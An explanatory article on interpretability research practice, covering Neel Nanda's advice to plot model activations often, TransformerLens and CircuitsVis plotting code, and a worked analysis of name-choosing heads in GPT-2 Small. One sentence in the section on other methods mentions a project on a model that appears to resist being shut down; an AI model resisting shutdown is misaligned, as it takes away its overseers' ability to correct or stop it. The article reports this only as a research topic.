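# Fast interactive plots of model activations as a way to explore in interpretability research

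## Nanda's advice to plot early and often, and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output, and try to work out how those numbers produce its behaviour. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has for several years advised newcomers to the field to draw a lot of graphs. "Plot things early, often and in diverse ways", he wrote in the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook (a document that mixes text, runnable code and the code's output) for TransformerLens, the software library he created for this kind of research. In a guide for newcomers that he last updated in September 2025, he suggested making a new plot every few minutes, or faster, as long as the experiments run quickly.

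### What there is to plot

In the notebook, Nanda gives GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, the unfinished sentence "After John and Mary went to the store ...". Most readers would finish it with "Mary".

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example sentence has 17 tokens, counting the comma and a special marker that the library adds at the start. The model turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Activations are the numbers, or arrays of numbers, that the model computes internally while processing an input. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

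Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP layer, which processes the information at each position separately. The heads in a layer work independently. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in total. Researchers write L9H6 for head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

A head's attention pattern is a table of weights for how much each position draws on each earlier position. For the example sentence, the table is 17 by 17, and nearly half of it is empty because no position can draw on a later one. In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda explained that each position supplies a query (what kind of information would be useful here), a key (what kind of information this position has to offer) and a value (the information itself), and that the match between queries and keys sets the weights. The QK circuit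 is the part of the head that does the matching, and the OV circuit is the part that determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. For instance, at the final "to", a head's QK circuit might direct nearly all the head's attention to "Mary", while its OV circuit copies the name as a candidate for the next word.

After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. For the example, GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" a logit of 15.35, or probabilities of about 70% and 4.5%. Subtracting one logit from the other gives the logit difference, here 2.74, which fixes the ratio of the two probabilities:

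$$\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})} = e^{18.09 - 15.35} \approx 15$$

The logit difference is a convenient quantity to plot because it isolates the choice between the two names from everything else the model has to settle, such as whether a name should come next at all. And since the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split the logit difference into the amounts that individual layers or heads add to it directly. This is direct logit attribution. (The split is exact only if the researcher holds fixed the scale of a normalisation step just before the output, which in practice is an acceptable approximation.)

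Running a model on even one short sentence produces far more numbers than anyone can read. The residual stream holds 17 × 768, or 13,056, of them at each layer, and the 144 attention patterns add about 22,000 usable weights. A reader can take in a grid of 144 coloured cells, one per head, in a few seconds. This is why the starter guide that Nanda published in December 2022 lists data visualisation among the field's core skills.

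The form of the plot also matters, which is why Nanda advises plotting "in diverse ways". Just before giving this advice in the notebook, he drew a heat map of one measurement for each of the 144 heads and found it hard to interpret. He then plotted the same measurements against a second set in a scatter plot, and the heads fell into recognisable groups.

### Why plot so often

Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides research into four stages. Ideation is choosing a problem. During exploration, the researcher has no definite hypothesis and may not know what to ask. Understanding begins when the researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. Distillation is reducing the findings to a few claims, with enough evidence to persuade a sceptical outsider. Nanda expects people to return from understanding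 to exploration whenever an experiment gives a strange result.

Constant plotting belongs mainly to the exploration stage, where success means gaining information. A day that yields no result but a much better question is therefore a good day, and Nanda thinks finding the right question is often most of the work. In his experience, beginners tend to get stuck at this stage because they believe they are already in the understanding stage and should have a plan. He tells them that working out what is going on, and what the plan should be, often takes more than half of a project.

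Exploring without a plan could easily become aimless, so Nanda advises researchers to check whether they are learning enough per unit of time. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should change approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem. Before running any experiment that takes more than half an hour, researchers should look for a faster way to get the same information. At one plot every five minutes, two hours allows 24 plots, which seems a fair trial for most ideas, but the two-hour rule would be close to useless at one plot an hour.

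Plotting quickly also helps researchers learn. Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes to get feedback on them. Feedback takes minutes or hours for writing an experiment and reading its result, weeks for choosing which experiment to run next, and months for having good research ideas. People improve by making predictions and seeing which ones fail, so a beginner who guesses what each plot will look like before drawing it can collect dozens of corrections in a day. These corrections are supposed to build intuition about how models behave.

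Having a guess is an essential part of exploring with plots. Nanda told The Inside View that he had been most productive when working without a set direction, when he was confused and would "just go and plot stuff". But he also said that a researcher with no idea of what is going on will struggle to notice anything surprising, and he recommended holding at least two hypotheses and expecting them all to be wrong.

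This advice is based on experience, mostly Nanda's own. He had supervised more than 20 papers by 2025, which gives the advice some weight, but he says the process reflects what worked for him and may not generalise. He has also said he has no idea whether working fast is good advice for beginners, since they have less sense of which shortcuts are safe.

### From Garcon to TransformerLens

Researchers can realistically make a plot every few minutes only if their software makes activations easy to access. Nanda first had such software at the AI company Anthropic, where he worked under Chris Olah, a founder of the field. Researchers there used an internal tool that *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as one of the core pieces of infrastructure behind the company's interpretability work.

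Then he left to do independent research and lost access to it. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* he recalls getting "extremely frustrated" with the open-source alternatives. There were excellent libraries for running and training models, but very little for looking inside them. He wrote TransformerLens (at first called EasyTransformer) to fill the gap, with Garcon as its main inspiration. Its stated purpose is to minimize the delay between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result, so that research can "feel like play". Nanda seems to mean this literally. When asked on the podcast AXRP (2023) why he does mechanistic interpretability, he first answered that it was fun.

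A single command runs the model on a text and stores every activation under a name. Another line or two of code can plot, for example, all the attention patterns in layer 0. The library also places a "hook point" around each activation, where the researcher can read or overwrite the value while the model runs. Nanda adapted this idea from Garcon. Models share a layout, so code for one usually works on another. The Main Demo mentions more than 40 models. Version 3.6.0 supports 249 checkpoints and aliases, according to Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server*, a page about a tool that uses the library.

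### The tutorials and recordings

Nanda does much of his teaching through worked examples that people can run or watch. The starting point for newcomers on TransformerLens' *Tutorials* page is the Main Demo. It covers loading a model, storing its activations, displaying attention patterns and editing activations through hooks, and then uses these techniques to find induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. If "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in an article, an induction head lets the model predict "Jordan" after the next "Michael".

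To find these heads, Nanda generates 50 random tokens, repeats them once, and plots the model's prediction error at each position. The error is very high through the first half, because random tokens are unpredictable, and falls sharply when the repetition starts. In the second copy, an induction head should attend 49 positions back, so he then measures how much each head attends to the token at that distance.

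The tutorials page describes the Exploratory Analysis notebook as probably the best place to go next and tells readers to "steal liberally" from its code. The notebook analyses a real behaviour of GPT-2 Small, the choice of a name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, and deliberately favours speed over rigour. Another demo, the Interactive Neuroscope, shows how strongly a neuron responds to each part of a text and updates as the user edits it.

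Nanda's recordings of his research show work that a tidy notebook leaves out. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, from November 2022, he filmed himself investigating a small transformer without positional embeddings, which normally encode each token's place in the text. Attention alone does not distinguish neighbouring tokens from distant ones, so it was unclear whether such a model could learn to predict the previous token. A two-layer model could, by working out the positions. The video includes 15 minutes of debugging sudden jumps in the training error, and Nanda wanted viewers to see how long research takes and how often it goes wrong. He also cautioned that he had picked a small, self-contained question because it would record well. By the time of his 2023 interview with The Inside View, he had published seven hours of such sessions and had another 16 hours unreleased. The 2025 guide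 still cites them as examples of the right pace.

Nanda's fullest account of plotting in real research is a write-up of his work on Othello-GPT, a transformer that an earlier team had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. That team found that the model's activations encoded the state of the board, but apparently in a complicated, nonlinear form. Nanda got his core results in about 20 hours. He describes the method as a cycle of being confused, plotting a lot, being slightly less confused, and repeating.

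Some plots were much more useful than others. Direct logit attribution, layer by layer, suggested that a few late layers contributed most to the output. Nanda then plotted attention patterns but learned little from them. Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run to measure its effect on the output, was more useful. He took two games that differed only in the last move, a change that made one square illegal to play, and found that patching a single neuron restored 75% of the effect.

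To see what this neuron responded to, he took the 30 positions (out of about 3,000) where it was most active and plotted the average board as a heat map. The pattern became clear when he marked the pieces by whose turn it was, instead of as black and white. The neuron responded when one player held a certain square and the opponent held the square diagonally next to it. This suggested to him that the model tracks "mine" and "theirs". He tested the idea with a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a single direction in the activations corresponding to some fact, and the probe worked. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that simple vector arithmetic along such directions could control the model's behaviour.

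Nanda thinks he got lucky with this project, so it is weak evidence for the method in general. But it is a good illustration of why frequent plotting is only worthwhile if each plot is quick to make. He spent about four hours making attractive interactive plots and fixing bugs in their animations, and concluded that he could have managed with far less.

### Plotting among other ways of looking

In the 2025 guide, plotting is one of several ways to gather raw material during the exploration stage. Nanda tells researchers who feel stuck to read the model's outputs, including any written-out reasoning, read examples from the dataset, and change the prompt to see what happens. He says the right first step is often to talk to the model. He also recommends probes, sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once) and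 attribution graphs, which map how such features influence one another and the output. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he considers boring and effective.

Part of the reason is that Nanda's aim changed. The early notebooks date from when he hoped to reverse-engineer models in detail, one attention head at a time. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's later move to work it can test on concrete, safety-relevant tasks. A plot of an attention pattern may be a poor place to start on questions like why a model appears to resist being shut down. He supervised one project on apparent self-preservation that began with simple changes to the prompt and never needed anything more elaborate.

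The 2022 starter guide told readers to learn a plotting library and to practise on scatter plots and heat maps. Nanda's favourite library was Plotly. The 2025 guide's list of tools includes TransformerLens and nnsight, which is better suited to large models, but no plotting library. Nanda now treats language models as a core part of writing research code, so the choice of plotting library probably matters less.

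## How the plots are made in a notebook

Drawing an attention pattern takes only a few lines of code. TransformerLens gets the numbers out of the model, and a short helper function turns them into a picture. In TransformerLens' Main Demo, Nanda runs GPT-2 Small on a 33-token sentence from the abstract of the original GPT-2 paper. In the library's current version, the code to plot one head's attention pattern for that sentence looks roughly like this:

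```python
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
patterns = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"][0]    # 12 x 33 x 33
imshow(patterns[7], xaxis="Source", yaxis="Destination", title="L0H7")
```

The first line loads the model. `run_with_cache` runs it on the sentence and returns the logits and a cache of the activations. The third line looks up the attention patterns for layer 0. The `[0]` at the end of that line selects the first text, because the model can process several texts at once and the library keeps a dimension for them even when there is only one. The Main Demo uses a shorthand for the lookup, `cache["pattern", 0, "attn"]`, which specifies the kind of activation and the layer number.

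This leaves an array of 12 × 33 × 33 numbers, or one 33 × 33 table for each of the 12 heads. Each row is a position that receives information (the destination), and each column is a position that the information comes from (the source). The last line passes the table for head 7 to the plotting helper.

At this point the numbers are still in a PyTorch tensor, the format the model uses for its calculations, and they may be in the graphics card's memory. The helper copies them into ordinary memory as a NumPy array, the standard Python format for tables of numbers. Plotly builds a figure from the array, and the browser draws it.

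### The three helpers

Both of Nanda's demo notebooks define the same three helpers near the top: `imshow` for heat maps, `line` for line graphs and `scatter` for scatter plots. Each is a thin wrapper around the Plotly function of the same name. Nanda explained his choice of Plotly in his 2022 starter guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*. He found Matplotlib, the most popular alternative, "really annoying, unintuitive and limiting", but said it was the easiest to get help with from a search engine or ChatGPT. Matplotlib usually produces a still image in a notebook, but a reader can zoom in on a Plotly figure and hover over any point to see its value.

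Slightly shortened, the heat map helper is:

```python
def imshow(array, xaxis="", yaxis="", **kwargs):
    px.imshow(utils.to_numpy(array), labels={"x": xaxis, "y": yaxis},
              color_continuous_scale="RdBu", color_continuous_midpoint=0.0,
              **kwargs).show()
```

The colour settings are the most useful part of the helper. They make negative numbers red, positive numbers blue and zero nearly white, because researchers often want to know whether a component pushes the model towards the right answer or away from it. Without the midpoint setting, which keeps the palest colour at zero, Plotly would stretch the colours from the smallest value to the largest. If the values ran from −1 to 3, the palest colour would fall at 1, and a head with a helpful effect of 0.5 would look slightly red.

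Fixing the midpoint of the colour scale doesn't fix its range, so a single very large value can make everything else look almost white. The same shade of blue can also stand for different amounts in two plots. When Nanda plots a score that always lies between −1 and 1, he sets the limits of the scale by hand (`zmin` and `zmax`). Attention weights are never negative, so a plot of them uses only the blue half of the scale.

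The `**kwargs` at the end passes any further options to Plotly. This keeps the helper short, because a researcher can add a title or change the limits without rewriting it. The version of `imshow` in TransformerLens' Exploratory Analysis Demo leaves the axis names to these options too. The names are easy to forget, and GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the shape of an unlabelled grid doesn't show which axis is layers and which is heads.

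Hover labels similarly help with individual points. Each dot in the Exploratory notebook's scatter plots is a head, and printing all 144 names would cover the graph, so Nanda passes a list of names from L0H0 to L11H11, and each name appears when the reader points at its dot. In one of these plots he also colours the dots by layer. A line graph follows the residual stream through the model at 25 points: one at the start of each layer, one after each layer's attention heads, and one at the end. The horizontal axis goes up in half-layers, and the hover label gives the exact place.

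Plotly positions columns by their labels, so two columns labelled with the same token land on the same spot. One of the notebook's prompts, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", has 15 tokens, including the start marker, but only 12 different ones, because "John", "the" and "to" each appear twice. Nanda avoids the overlap by adding each token's position to its label, so the two Johns become "John_2" and "John_10".

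Even with this fix, the labels can mislead. The notebook's patching heat maps average over eight prompts but take their labels from the first one, so the column labelled "shops" also includes results from prompts about a park. Nanda calls this an abuse of notation. The averaging works here only because he chose prompts with the same number of tokens and the names in the same positions.

### Matching the plot to the data

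The shape of the array largely decides which plot to use. The demos use these combinations:

| Data | Plot | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One number per position or per layer | Line graph | Prediction error along a repeated random text |
| One number per head | 12 × 12 heat map | How strongly each head acts as an induction head |
| One number per layer and position | 12 × 15 heat map | Effect of patching the residual stream at each place |
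| Two numbers per head | Scatter plot of 144 dots | One patching measurement against another |
| Whole attention patterns for several heads | CircuitsVis | All the heads in layer 0 |

A heat map has only two axes, so the researcher has to reduce arrays with more than two dimensions before plotting them. Patching every head at every position separately would have given Nanda 12 × 12 × 15, or 2,160, results. He instead patched each head at all positions at once, which gave a 12 × 12 grid but didn't show where in the sentence each head mattered.

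Treescope, a notebook viewer from Google DeepMind, makes some of these choices unnecessary because it can display an array with more than two dimensions by laying out smaller grids inside a larger one. This is useful for a first look at an unfamiliar array. Plotly is better for comparing two measurements or tracking one across layers.

### CircuitsVis and its origins

Attention patterns are hard to read apart from the text they describe. For these, Nanda uses CircuitsVis, a library by Alan Cooney that shows the patterns next to the words. It needs two inputs: a list of the tokens as text, and an array with dimensions for head, destination and source. The 12 × 33 × 33 array from layer 0 is already in this form, so one more line displays it:

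```python
cv.attention.attention_patterns(tokens=str_tokens, attention=patterns)
```

The result is a small grid for each head, with the sentence alongside. Hovering over a head brings up its pattern, and hovering over a token shows the attention weights for that token. Clicking locks the selection so that it stays when the reader moves the mouse. To show a single head, the researcher has to pass a 1 × 33 × 33 array, because the function doesn't accept a two-dimensional one.

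A related function, `attention_heads`, also takes a list of names, so a researcher can show heads from different layers side by side, each with its own label. Nanda does this in the Exploratory notebook with the heads that affect the answer most.

CircuitsVis is based on PySvelte, a library that Anthropic released for putting web-based visualisations into notebooks. The public version of PySvelte had only one visualisation, for attention patterns, and Anthropic did not maintain it. It was also hard to install because it had to compile its graphics on the user's machine with Node, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. This step often failed in hosted notebooks such as Google Colab. Nanda made his own copy of the code, but it still required the compilation step.

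CircuitsVis avoids that step for most users. Its graphics are components written in React, a JavaScript framework, and its package page explains how to load them ready-made from a public server. The same components work in an ordinary web page, so a researcher can publish the interactive figure from the notebook. Without internet access, a notebook may show an empty space instead of the figure.

CircuitsVis is a small library, with 235 stars and 15 open issues on GitHub according to Ecosyste.ms' May 2025 listing, *CircuitsVis*. Its gallery has moved to the TransformerLens organisation's site, and the Main Demo still used the library in January 2026. CircuitsVis takes only a list and an array as input, so changes to TransformerLens are unlikely to break it, and it can also display patterns from other libraries.

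BertViz, an older tool by Jesse Vig, draws attention as lines between words, with stronger lines for larger weights. It can also show thumbnails of every head in every layer, which is useful when the researcher doesn't yet know where to look. The Interactive Neuroscope is better for seeing how a neuron's response changes with the text. All of these tools show a model's behaviour on whatever text the user supplies, whereas Anthropic designed HeadVis to show what a head does across a broad range of texts.

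### Where it stops being fast

Attention patterns grow with the square of the length of the text. For the 33-token sentence, the patterns of all 144 heads take up about 0.6 MB at four bytes per number. GPT-2 Small can read at most 1,024 tokens, and at that length the patterns contain

$$144 \times 1{,}024 \times 1{,}024 \approx 151 \text{ million weights},$$

or about 604 MB. The text is 31 times as long, but the patterns need about 960 times the memory.

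The full cache also stores the raw scores from which the model computes the attention weights, and these take up another 604 MB. The residual stream, the MLP layers and everything else add about 0.7 GB, bringing the total to roughly 1.9 GB for one text. A batch of eight texts would need more than 15 GB, nearly all the memory of a 16 GB graphics card.

Most plots use only a small part of this, so the library lets researchers say in advance what they want:

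```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(
    text, names_filter=["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"], stop_at_layer=1)
```

`names_filter` keeps only the activations named in its list. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the patterns for layer 0 take up about 50 MB. `stop_at_layer=1` ends the run before layer 1, so the model computes one layer instead of 12. In the Main Demo, Nanda confirms that these patterns are identical to those from a full run. Filtering by name saves memory at any depth, but stopping early helps only with early layers, because the model has to compute all the earlier layers to reach layer 11.

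The screen is a tighter limit than memory. A full-HD display has about 2 million pixels, and a single head's pattern for 1,024 tokens has about 1 million cells, so two heads would fill the screen at one pixel per cell, which is too small to read. The browser also has to receive all the data. As text, at about ten characters per number, the patterns of all 144 heads would take up 1.5 GB, which would probably freeze the notebook.

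For long texts, it therefore makes sense to summarise the activations before plotting them. In the Main Demo's search for induction heads, Nanda runs the model on ten random texts of 100 tokens each, which produces 14.4 million attention weights. A hook reduces each head's patterns to a single average as the model runs, leaving only 144 numbers to plot. He then plots a full attention pattern for just one high-scoring head, L5H5, on a 40-token text.

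Some plots are slow because of the experiment behind them. In a heat map of activation patching, each cell needs its own run of the model, so the 12 × 15 grid in the Exploratory notebook takes 180 runs. That is quick enough with GPT-2 Small, but the time needed rises with the size of the model and the length of the text. In his 2022 guide, Nanda recommended starting with small models for this reason. He said that a free Colab notebook could easily handle models up to GPT-2 Medium (about 300 million parameters), and that anything above about 7 billion was "completely not worth the effort". Hardware and software have improved since then, but small models are still much quicker to plot than large ones.

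### TransformerLens 3

Some of the code in Nanda's notebooks is now out of date. In April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced the library's largest update. Jonah Larson, a software engineer, had taken over as primary maintainer that February from Bryce Meyer, who did much of the design.

Earlier versions used a class called HookedTransformer, the library's own implementation of a transformer. Contributors had to fit every new model family into it, so support for new models lagged behind their release, and any mismatch with the original could introduce errors. The new class, TransformerBridge, takes the original model from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and adds hook points around its parts. At launch it supported about 9,000 models from 48 architectures. Glama lists 249 models, but that figure probably covers only the older class.

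The most important change for plotting is in how a model's weights are loaded. HookedTransformer simplified them during loading, for instance by merging parts of the normalisation steps into neighbouring layers. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new class leaves the weights as they are unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The simplification changes the residual stream but not the attention patterns. Attention plots therefore look the same either way, but code for plotting direct logit attribution, if copied from an old notebook, could produce a different plot without any error message.

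Old notebooks still run for now. Some activations have new names, but the library accepts the old ones throughout version 3, and attention patterns keep their old name. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove HookedTransformer, so new projects should use TransformerBridge. Work that needs several graphics cards is an exception, because the 3.0 release dropped the setting for this and Larson was still working out a replacement.

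### Plotting code written by AI

Nanda wrote these helpers in 2022, when researchers still typed most of their plotting code themselves. A language model can now produce a custom figure from a one-sentence request, including the kind of animated plot that took Nanda hours in his Othello project. Short helpers are still useful because they give every plot the same colours and axis order, making plots easier to compare.

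In his 2025 guide, Nanda also advises researchers to reimplement key experiments by hand. This is especially sensible for plots, because many mistakes still produce a normal-looking picture. If the code swaps the axes of a 12 × 12 grid, Plotly raises no error, and the value for L9H6 appears under L6H9. Both heads matter in the sentences about John and Mary, so even someone who knows the right answer might not notice the swap. A quick safeguard is to print one value from the array, such as row 9, column 6, and compare it with the hover label on the plot.

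Comparing a plot with the array it was drawn from catches errors in the drawing, but not in the calculation behind it. If the code reads the logits at the wrong token position, the plot will match the array and both will be wrong. Rewriting the experiment independently is a better test, at least for the few results that a project depends on.

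## A worked example: finding the heads that pick a name in GPT-2 Small

TransformerLens' Exploratory Analysis Demo works through a behaviour that other researchers had already analysed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", a task they called indirect object identification. Nanda wanted to see how much of their result he could recover with quick, generic plots. He says he already knew the answer, so the notebook illustrates exploration but is only weak evidence that someone could use the same plots to explain an unfamiliar behaviour.

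### Eight prompts and two guesses

Nanda uses four sentences with different pairs of names, each in two versions, which makes eight prompts. In the other version of the example, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The logit difference averages 3.55 over the eight prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name (Nanda rounds the difference to 3.5 and gets 33 to 1).

The individual values run from 1.72 to 5.77. In all four pairs, the model does better when the answer is the second of the two names mentioned. It also favours some names regardless of the sentence, with a fixed bias that raises John's logit by about 1 relative to Mary's. Averaging the two versions of each sentence cancels these preferences. The eight prompts seem typical, since Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 over 100,000 examples.

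Before plotting anything, Nanda wrote down how a transformer might do this. The repetition is easiest to detect at the second "John", where a head only has to look for an earlier copy of the same token. The model might then collect both names at the final "to" and use an MLP layer to delete "John", or a head at the final "to" might avoid "John" from the start and copy only "Mary". MLP layers should contribute a lot to the answer under the first option, and attention heads should under the second.

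### Which heads write the answer

Direct logit attribution can separate the two guesses. Apart from the fixed bias, which cancels over each pair of prompts, the logit difference is

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \frac{x}{s} \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at the final token after the last layer, and $s$ is the scale that the last normalisation step divides it by. Each $u$ is the list of 768 weights that turns the residual stream into one token's logit. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Since $x$ is the sum of the components' outputs, replacing $x$ with one component's output gives that component's share of the result. Nanda first checks the formula on the full $x$ and gets 3.552, which matches the model's own output.

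His first plot is a line graph of what the logit difference would be if the model stopped at each of 25 points. The model cannot do the task at all until layer 7. It gains nearly all of its ability from the attention heads in layer 9 and then gets worse. A second line graph, of each layer's own contribution, shows that the MLP layers add almost nothing and that attention in layers 10 and 11 lowers the logit difference. This favours the second guess, but each of those layers has 12 heads, and the graph doesn't separate them.

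In a heat map of all 144 heads, only a handful stand out. L9H6 and L9H9 help the most, with L9H9 contributing 2.99. L10H7 and L11H10 hurt the most, and L10H7 alone shifts the odds towards the wrong name by a factor of about seven.

Nanda then uses CircuitsVis to display the attention patterns of the three most helpful and three most harmful heads on the John and Mary prompt. Both groups attend from the final "to" to "Mary", so the patterns can't explain why one group raises Mary's logit and the other lowers it. The difference has to come from the heads' OV circuits, which Wang and colleagues confirmed by passing names directly through them. The name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time for the helpful heads, and 98% of the time for the harmful heads after the researchers reversed the sign of the output.

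Nanda did not know why a model would have heads that work against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023), which he co-authored, gives a good explanation for L10H7. When earlier layers already predict a token that appears in the text, L10H7 attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes "love" less likely and so "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything else the head does, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. This behavior is generally useful, but it hurts performance on the name task because the copied token there happens to be correct.

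### Tracing the information back

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step. It doesn't show how L9H9 comes to attend to "Mary" and not "John". For that, Nanda turns to activation patching, which needs two runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt, where John gives the bag. The corrupted run uses the version where Mary gives it, so the prompts differ in a single token. He repeats the corrupted run many times, each time replacing one activation with its value from the clean run, and scores the result:

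$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

All three terms are logit differences, with the clean prompt's answer counted as right. The average is 3.55 for the clean runs and −3.55 for the corrupted ones, because the corrupted prompts are the same eight in a different order. Suppose a patch leaves the model with no preference between the names, a logit difference of 0. The score is then

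$$\frac{0 - (-3.55)}{3.55 - (-3.55)} = \frac{3.55}{7.10} = 0.5$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean answer. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1.

The first patching heat map covers the residual stream at the start of each of the 12 layers and at each of the 15 tokens. In the early layers, the effect appears only at the second "John". Around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the final "to" and stays there. Nearly every other cell is blank. Some of this is true by construction, because patching the one token that differs at the start of layer 0 recreates the clean prompt. The jump to the final token is more informative, because it shows roughly where the model moves the information and that no other token holds it along the way.

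Nanda next patches the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer separately. Attention in layers 7 and 8 now matters a good deal, although it contributed little directly to the logits. Those layers presumably carry the information from the second "John" to the final "to". Among the MLP layers, only the first matters much, and Nanda suspects it mostly helps encode the input tokens, whatever the task.

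That last heat map could easily mislead, because patching one layer at a time can't detect a contribution that several layers share. Wang and colleagues also found that the model can still do the task without any one MLP layer after the first. But when they knocked out all the later MLP layers together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name the higher logit.

### The scatter plot

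Patching the output of each head at all positions gives another 12 × 12 heat map. The heads from layers 9 to 11 show up again, along with L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 in the middle of the model and L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9 near the start.

To find out what these heads do, Nanda patches their two parts separately, first the values (what a head moves) and then the attention pattern (where it moves that information from). The heat map for the values is hard to interpret because a reader has to remember which heads mattered in the previous heat map, find the same cells among 144, and judge whether each colour has faded.

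So he plots each head as a dot, with the score for patching its values on the horizontal axis and the score for patching its whole output on the vertical axis. The early and late heads lie close to the vertical line at zero, because their output matters but patching their values has almost no effect. The middle heads lie well away from that line. This plot is the basis for his advice to plot "in diverse ways". It works because the question was how two scores compare for each head, and a heat map shows only one score per head.

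Patching the attention patterns gives the opposite result, with large effects for the early and late heads and small ones for the middle heads. Each head's two partial scores add up to roughly the score for its whole output, which is a check that the split makes sense.

Nanda now hypothesizes that early heads detect at the second "John" that the name is repeated, and middle heads move this information to the final "to". Late heads would then use it to attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary".

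### The heads that looked one word too far

This hypothesis predicts where each group attends, so Nanda displays the attention patterns of the ten heads with the largest patching scores. As expected, the middle heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and the late heads attend from the same word to "Mary". Among the early heads, L3H0 attends from the second "John" to the first, but L5H5 and L6H9 attend to "and", the word after the first "John".

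That is how an induction head behaves. Finding induction heads here is odd, because nothing in the task depends on the word after "John".

Nanda first repeats an ordinary sentence and looks at the two heads' patterns. He then replaces the impression with a number. As in the Main Demo, he uses repeated random tokens, here two sequences of 100, and computes an induction score for every head:

$$\text{induction score} = \text{average of } A_{i,\,i-99} \text{ over the second copy}$$

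$A_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The earlier copy of each token is 100 positions back, so the token after that copy is 99 back. Averaging the attention to the token 100 positions back gives a duplicate-token score, and averaging the attention to the token one position back gives a previous-token score. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by relying on grammar or common phrases.

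The heat maps of these scores immediately show that L5H5 and L6H9 are induction heads and that L3H0 is a duplicate-token head. (The notebook once misprints L5H5 as L5H0, but its code plots the right head.) In a similar test, Wang and colleagues found L5H5 and L6H9 among the five heads with the highest induction scores. The score measures only attention, so a head that attends to the right place and then suppresses the token there would score just as well. The maps also show many induction heads that play no part in this task, and Nanda had no explanation for them.

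He guessed that the model already had induction heads for other purposes and reused them because they respond only when a token repeats. This is more plausible given another result from Wang and colleagues, who altered what the middle heads send to the final "to". Reversing the information about which name was repeated lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the information about where that name first appeared lowered it to −0.99. The late heads seem to rely mainly on location, and a head that attends to the word after "John" can supply that about as well as one that attends to "John" itself.

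### Eleven heads out of 26

By the time Nanda compares his results with the published circuit, he has named 11 of its heads:

| Class of head | Role | Heads in the circuit | Found with the plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Attend from the second "John" to the first | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | L3H0 |
| Previous token | Mark "and" as the word after "John" | L2H2, L4H11 | None |
| Induction | Attend from the second "John" to "and" | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | L5H5, L6H9 |
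| S-inhibition | Steer the name movers away from "John" | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | All |
| Name mover | Copy "Mary" to the output | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L9H6, L9H9 |
| Negative name mover | Lower the logit of "Mary" | L10H7, L11H10 | Both |
| Backup name mover | Copy names if the name movers fail | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | None |

A few generic plots were enough to find 11 heads, including the most important ones, and to reach a three-part explanation that matches the paper's.

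Nanda missed the previous-token heads because of his choice of corrupted prompt. These heads act at the word after the first "John", and the clean and corrupted prompts are identical through that word. The activations there are identical too, so patching them changes nothing. Prompts that differed in the first half of the sentence could have revealed these heads.

The backup name movers were harder to find because they do little while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well various scores pick them out. The best standard score taken from the intact model ranked a backup head above another head about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the three name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%.

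Nanda demonstrates the effect by setting the output of L9H9 to zero at the final token. The logit difference drops from 3.55 to 2.92. (The notebook's text gives 2.99, but its printed output is 2.92.) If nothing else had changed, losing the head's own contribution would have lowered it to 0.57. A scatter plot of every head's contribution before and after shows which heads compensate. L10H10, a backup name mover, contributes about 0.8 more than before, and L10H7 lowers the logit difference by about 1 less.

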